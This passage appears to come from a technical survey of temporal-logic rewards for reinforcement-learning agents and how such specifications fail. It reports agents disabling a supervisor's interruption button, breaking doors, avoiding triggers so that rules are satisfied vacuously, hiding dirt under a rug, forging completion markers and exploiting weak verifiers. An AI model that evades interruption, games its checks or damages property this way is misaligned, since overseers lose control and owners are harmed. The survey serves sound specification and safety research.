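Someone who says "go to the living room but avoid the kitchen" also expects the robot not to damage the house, but the formula F l ∧ G ¬k doesn't include that requirement. Suppose the living-room door is shut, and the robot can either wait 20 steps for somebody to open it or break through in 5. With γ = 0.95, waiting has a value of 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 and breaking the door has a value of 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77. Removing the discount makes the two options equal only if somebody is certain to come. If there is a 2% chance that nobody does, breaking the door still scores higher, because it succeeds with probability 1 and waiting succeeds with probability 0.98.

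The damage doesn't show up in the satisfaction score or the trace, since both runs are a series of ∅ labels followed by {l}. A tester has to check things the formula doesn't cover, for example by comparing the house before and after a run or by watching the runs that finish surprisingly fast.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, and groups systems that broke unstated constraints separately from systems that exploited a flawed reward. Its cases come from ordinary objectives. Few experiments directly test agents trained with temporal logic. The main one, *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026), uses small simulated worlds in which a program could compute the best policy exactly.

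In one of these worlds, a supervisor can interrupt the agent on its way to a goal, but the agent can press a button that disables the interruption. When Bacchiani trained 50 agents on the ordinary task reward, 47 learned to press the button. None did when the reward came from F goal ∧ G ¬button. Those agents satisfied the formula with probability 0.5, the highest possible, presumably because interruptions kept them from the goal the rest of the time. If so, they left the button alone only because the formula included G ¬button, since an agent trained on F goal alone could raise its probability of success from 0.5 to 1 by pressing it.

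One remedy is a list of standing rules, such as G ¬door_damaged, that a program adds to every task formula with ∧. *VIGIL* (2026) enforces such rules on AI agents while they work, using a policy language based on finite-trace temporal logic, with rules evaluated over the whole run. But a list of prohibitions covers only the harms somebody thought of. *Agents as Software* (2026) describes an agent that could leak a password without violating the specification the system enforces. The paper suggests instead listing the kinds of action an agent may take, so that the system would flag the leak because it isn't on the list. Such a list would also block harmless actions that the designer forgot, and a robot allowed to open doors might still open one too hard.

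### Planning for several possible formulas

Sometimes the designer only suspects that a condition applies. For the kitchen order, the owner might want the robot to stay out of the kitchen permanently (A, F l ∧ G ¬k) or only on the way (B, ¬k U l). *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019) keeps all the candidate formulas and gives each a probability of being the right one.

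Suppose A has probability 0.3 and B has 0.7. A run scores +1 for each formula it satisfies and −1 for each one it violates. Shah and colleagues describe four ways to combine these scores into a reward:

- **Most likely** uses only the formula with the highest probability.
- **Maximum coverage** adds up the scores and ignores the probabilities.
- **Minimum regret** multiplies each score by the formula's probability before adding.
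- **Chance constrained** keeps the most likely formulas until their probabilities add up to at least 1 − δ, where δ is the risk the designer will accept, then scores those as minimum regret does.

| Run | Most likely | Maximum coverage | Minimum regret | Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, living room (satisfies both) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Hall, living room, kitchen (satisfies only B) | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
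| Hall, kitchen, living room (satisfies neither) | −1 | −2 | −1 | −0.7 |

Under "most likely", the robot has no reason to stay out of the kitchen after its errand. The same is true of the chance-constrained reward at δ = 0.3, which drops A. Maximum coverage and minimum regret both favour the first run, which is acceptable whichever formula is right.

These two criteria can rank runs differently when the formulas conflict. In one of the paper's examples, a run can satisfy either two unlikely formulas, with probabilities 0.05 and 0.15, or a third with probability 0.8. Maximum coverage scores the first option 1 and the second −1, so the agent ignores the formula that is probably right. Minimum regret scores them −0.6 and 0.6, so the agent chooses the second. Shah and colleagues recommend maximum coverage when the formulas come from different experts, and minimum regret when a program has inferred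 them from demonstrations.

In a test of the method, a robot arm set a table with eight objects, three of which had to be placed in a fixed order because they stack. A program had inferred 25 candidate formulas from 30 demonstrations. The correct formula was only the fourth most likely, and the most likely one left out part of the required order.

| Criterion | Formulas used | Automaton states | Violations in 20,000 simulated runs |
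|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 10,080 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 13 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 5 |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 3 |

Using three formulas instead of one prevented nearly all the violations, and adding the other 22 made little further difference. The extra caution also reduced variety. There were 6,720 valid orders, but the minimum-regret robot used only 1,962 different orders, while the chance-constrained robot at δ = 0.3 used 4,882.

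None of the four criteria accounts for how bad it would be to violate a formula. A formula with probability 0.01 contributes 1% of the minimum-regret score, whether it protects a cheap mug or an heirloom. If no candidate formula mentions the door, the robot can still break it under any of the criteria.

### Avoiding the trigger

Suppose a robot is given the formula G(request → F deliver), which means "whenever somebody presses the request button, make a delivery then or later". If the robot leaves the button working and makes the required deliveries on 95% of runs, it satisfies the formula with probability 0.95. If it disables the button before anyone presses it, no request ever occurs, so the implication is true at every step and the probability is 1. The incentive to disable the button grows with the number of requests. If the robot fulfills each request with probability 0.95, independently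 of the others, it fulfills all the requests in a run of ten only about 60% of the time.

This is called vacuous satisfaction. Researchers in formal verification have had methods for detecting it since 2001, and *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that the check is now standard in commercial model checkers, which test whether a design satisfies a formula. Bacchiani adapts the idea to learned policies. To find out whether "deliver" mattered in a successful run, we replace it with "false" in the formula and check the run again. The formula becomes G(request → F false), which is equivalent to G ¬request (no request ever occurs). A run without requests still passes, so deliveries played no part in its success. The vacuity score is the share of successful runs that also pass this stricter formula. If 70 of 100 successful runs contain no request, the score is 0.7.

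In Bacchiani's main example, an agent has to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. If it steps on an activation square, it must later visit a reset square:

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset).

Two eight-move routes satisfy the formula. One crosses both squares, and the other misses the activation square. Of 50 agents rewarded only for satisfying the formula, 44 had higher vacuity scores than the average of other agents that performed equally well. On average, the 50 agents scored 0.24 higher. Agents that also received rewards for progress towards satisfying the formula scored 0.17 lower on average than comparable agents. The choice of reward therefore affected whether agents ever carried out the reset, although their satisfaction probabilities and task rewards were the same.

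Avoiding a trigger is sometimes legitimate. In a taxi task, every trained agent avoided the condition that would have required a maintenance visit, which is probably what a taxi owner would want. But a robot that prevents fires and a robot that cuts the fire alarm's wire both satisfy G(alarm → F evacuate) vacuously, because the alarm never sounds, and they get the same vacuity score.

To tell whether an agent responds to a trigger or avoids it, a tester can check whether triggers become rarer during training, and find out why. The tester can also press the request button and see whether a delivery follows. Bacchiani recommends test scenarios that force the trigger, because an agent that has always avoided it hasn't shown what it would do when the trigger occurs.

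Adding F request to the formula is a weaker remedy. If the robot can press the button itself, it can make one request, deliver once and then disable the button. Adding G button_works rules out disabling the button, but the robot might still block the way to it.

Bacchiani proves that another test, removing a clause and retraining the agent to see whether its behaviour changes, can give misleading results. If some policy satisfies the full formula with probability 1, it also satisfies the weaker formula with probability 1, so it is optimal for both. Any difference between the two trained agents may then reflect only which optimal policy each happened to find. The problem is common in practice. Bacchiani examined 4,526 parts of 173 published task specifications, and only 631 passed a first screening for this kind of experiment.

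Comparing two incompatible formulas, one requiring the activation square and the other forbidding it, did show a clear effect. All 50 agents trained on each formula learned to satisfy it.

### Making the assumption false

Designers often write tasks in the form "if the environment behaves, then the robot succeeds". In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) compare this to a coach's promise to win a match as long as none of the team's players gets injured. The coach can keep that promise by injuring one of the players near the end of the match.

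For a household robot, the formula might be G hall_clear → F delivered. A robot that delivers on 90% of runs when the hall is clear scores 0.9. It can score 1 by leaving a chair in the hall, which makes the assumption G hall_clear false.

Existing tools produce such strategies. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes two robots that share a small maze with a narrow passage in the middle. The first robot's formula requires it to keep visiting two corners, provided that the second keeps visiting the other two. A tool called slugs computed a strategy in which the first robot waits until the second has left one of the second robot's corners, then moves there and stays forever. The second robot can no longer visit that corner, so the first satisfies its formula without visiting its own corners again. Slugs computed this strategy from a known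 model, not by reinforcement learning, but a learning agent with the same objective would have the same incentive.

Majumdar and colleagues add the condition that, at every point in a run, the other robot can still meet its goals. Their algorithm then finds the cooperative strategy, in which the robots take turns. No LTL formula can express this condition, because the condition concerns what the other robot could do as well as what it does. The algorithm also needs a model of the environment, which a reinforcement-learning agent usually lacks.

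Changing the rewards is simpler. Bloem and colleagues discuss a scheme that gives 2 whenever the robot succeeds, 1 if both the assumption and the delivery fail, and 0 if the robot fails although the assumption held. When the hall is clear, the honest robot, which succeeds 90% of the time, now gets 1.8 on average, while a robot that blocks the hall and doesn't deliver gets 1. But an honest robot with a success rate of p gets 2p on average, so blocking the hall still earns a higher reward if p is below one half.

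If an assumption fails more often when the trained robot is present than when it is switched off, the robot may be making it fail. A designer with a model can also look for this problem in advance. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes a check that finds the positions from which a system can force certain assumptions to fail.

### After a violation

Once a robot with the order F l ∧ G ¬k has entered the kitchen, it scores zero whatever it does next, so it has no reason to leave the kitchen or finish the errand. If training episodes end at the first violation, it has also never practised what to do after one. A tester can start the robot in the kitchen and see whether it leaves.

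A failed assumption has a similar effect, except that every continuation counts as a success. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight-control system built on the assumption that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 or more arrive, the system satisfies its formula whatever it does next, so it might stop serving planes altogether.

Graded satisfaction gives the agent a reason to limit the damage. Anevlavis, Philippe and colleagues (2021), in *Being correct is not enough*, study robust LTL, which has five truth values instead of two. For G ¬k, they are, from best to worst:

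1. The robot is never in the kitchen.
2. It is in the kitchen for only finitely many steps.
3. It keeps entering and leaving forever.
4. It is outside the kitchen for only finitely many steps.
5. It is always in the kitchen.

A robot that has slipped into the kitchen can now do better by leaving for good. Robust LTL also changes the meaning of "if … then", so that a small failure of the assumption doesn't excuse a complete failure by the robot. However, it doesn't count violations, so one step in the kitchen and a thousand get the same grade. It is also of little use for errands that end, because on a finite run every number of visits is finite. (GLTL's expiring operators soften violations too, but they led to the red block in the bin.)

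### When no policy can succeed

If the only way to the living room is through the kitchen, no policy has any chance of satisfying F l ∧ G ¬k (eventually reach the living room and never enter the kitchen). All policies tie, so training can return any of them, and the automatic satisfiability check does not detect the problem.

An impossible task keeps the satisfaction score at zero throughout training, but a possible task can do the same. In one of Bacchiani's grids, the agent had to visit several colours while obeying rules about walls and bombs. Agents rewarded only for satisfying the formula failed in all 28 training runs, even with up to two million episodes, while agents given extra rewards for progress succeeded in all 28. Before concluding that a task is impossible, a designer should therefore try a more informative reward or, if a model of the environment is available, compute the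 best satisfaction probability directly.

Minimum-violation methods look for the least bad policy. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) gives each formula its own reward and finds the plan with the highest total. If F l is worth 10 and G ¬k is worth 5, the robot crosses the kitchen, and if the values are swapped, it stays out. G ¬k is still either true or false, so a robot that crosses gets the same total however long it spends in the kitchen. *Learning Minimally-Violating Continuous Control for Infeasible Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) uses reinforcement learning and adds a penalty at each step where the robot departs from what the automaton requires, so a short crossing gets a smaller penalty than a long one.

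The designer still has to decide how bad each violation is, much as with penalties in an ordinary reward. If the designer chooses wrongly, a robot that can't carry out an order may violate it in a way the owner wouldn't want. For example, if the kitchen floor has just been varnished, the owner would probably prefer the robot to stay in the hall and report the problem, as LTL-Transfer does when it lacks a safe skill.

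Another option is to add an assumption that makes the task possible. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, compute assumptions that are as weak as possible and constrain only the environment. For the kitchen order, the result might be "if somebody eventually unlocks the garden door, reach the living room without entering the kitchen". If the assumption could also constrain the robot, the robot might satisfy the new formula by holding the garden door shut.

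### Does temporal logic prevent reward hacking?

In the 2016 paper that introduced truncated LTL, Li and colleagues present temporal-logic rewards as a way to deal with reward hacking. They use the term for the difficulty of expressing a complex task accurately in a reward function. Their example is an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded each time it picks up rubbish and learns to make messes so it can clean them up.

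A formula such as F G ¬mess, "eventually the office is clean for good", removes that incentive, because a robot that spills the bin and tidies up scores no more than one that just tidies. But the formula still allows the robot to spill the bin.

Temporal logic can also remove the need to balance several rewards by hand. Li and colleagues taught a robot arm to put bread in a toaster, using the formula's robustness degree as the reward. The arm succeeded in all ten test trials. With a hand-designed reward, which had three weights to tune, it never learned when to open its gripper.

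This is good evidence that the formula was easier to learn from, but weaker evidence that it captured the whole task. The training curves compare the two rewards by the formula's robustness, which favours the agent trained on the formula. The formula also leaves out the bread. It requires the gripper to avoid the table and toaster, stay closed until it reaches the slot, and then stay open, so an arm that started with an empty gripper could satisfy it.

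Maximising robustness can even favour a policy that violates the formula more often. *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2017), a later paper on the same approach, points out that positive robustness guarantees satisfaction. This is true of a single run, but a learning agent maximises average robustness over many runs. Suppose one policy has a robustness of 0.1 on every run, while another has 1.0 on half its runs and −0.2 on the other half. The second has the higher average, 0.4, but violates the formula on half its runs.

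*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides reward hacking into reward gaming, where the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function, and reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. Temporal logic helps with some kinds of gaming but not with tampering.

| Kind of hacking | Example | Effect of a temporal-logic reward |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the same reward repeatedly | Making a mess to clean it up | Removes the gain if the formula pays once per run |
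| Exploiting badly chosen weights | Reaching the toaster but ignoring the gripper | Removes the weights, though robustness still depends on units |
| Skipping a required step | Filing a report before checking it | Removes the gain if the formula states the order and the detectors are reliable |
| Exploiting something the formula omits | Breaking a door | None |
| Fooling a detector | Hiding dirt under a rug | None |
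| Tampering with the reward | Editing the program that computes it | None |

A correctly translated formula can still rely on a flawed detector, and recent experiments with ordinary rewards show how readily agents exploit such flaws. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained an agent on a sensor that counted clean-looking cells. The agent could carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and it learned to use the rug. It ended with a sensor score of 23 out of 24 and no dirt in the bin. Covering the dirt would also satisfy a formula such as F looks_clean if its detector used the same sensor.

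Osei then penalised the agent for covering dirt or for still holding some at the end, and added demonstrations of honest cleaning. The agent stopped using the rug and put two of the four pieces of dirt in the bin. The paper reports that these changes eliminated the gaming, but its totals include one penalised event in the final run. Since the agent covered nothing, it must have still been holding a piece of dirt at the end.

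An exact checker can still reward the wrong behavior if the specification is weak. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained language models to write programs that a verifier could prove correct against formal contracts (not temporal logic). The models went from earning 2.2% of the verification reward to earning 58.1%, but Tan found that they were exploiting weak contracts instead of solving the intended problems. After Tan removed the weak tasks, a further round of training raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

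A model that writes its own specifications can likewise earn reward by making them trivial. *SpecRL* (2026) gives trivial specifications a reward of zero, while *Re:Form* (2025) rewards specifications that are logically stronger than a reference. Either method could help when a model writes temporal formulas, but a stronger formula can still leave out the door.

A formula can specify the right order of events without ensuring that each event really happens. The formula ¬report U checked rules out filing the report before "checked" is true. But if "checked" is true whenever a certain file exists, an agent can create the file and skip the check. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which uses ordinary grading, includes a category for agents that skip required steps or forge the markers meant to prove completion.

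An explicit prohibition that appears only in a prompt helps but isn't fully reliable. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested language models, most of them now superseded, in eight settings that didn't involve temporal logic. Telling the models not to exploit a particular weakness reduced the behaviour substantially but didn't end it. In four pairs of models, the version trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning exploited weaknesses 32% to 170% more often than the version without it. A prohibition inside a formula also affects the reward during training, which may be why none of Bacchiani's agents trained with formulas pressed the button.

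Bacchiani's worlds are too small to show how often larger agents would find such loopholes. Researchers could adapt the design of *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), which trained a language model with 4 billion parameters against deliberately weakened verifiers while an exact verifier scored every output. With one of the weakened verifiers, the model earned less true reward in every replication than a model trained on the exact reward. A temporal-logic version could train agents on F l in houses where the shortest route crosses the kitchen, and score every run with F l ∧ G ¬k ∧ G ¬door_damaged.
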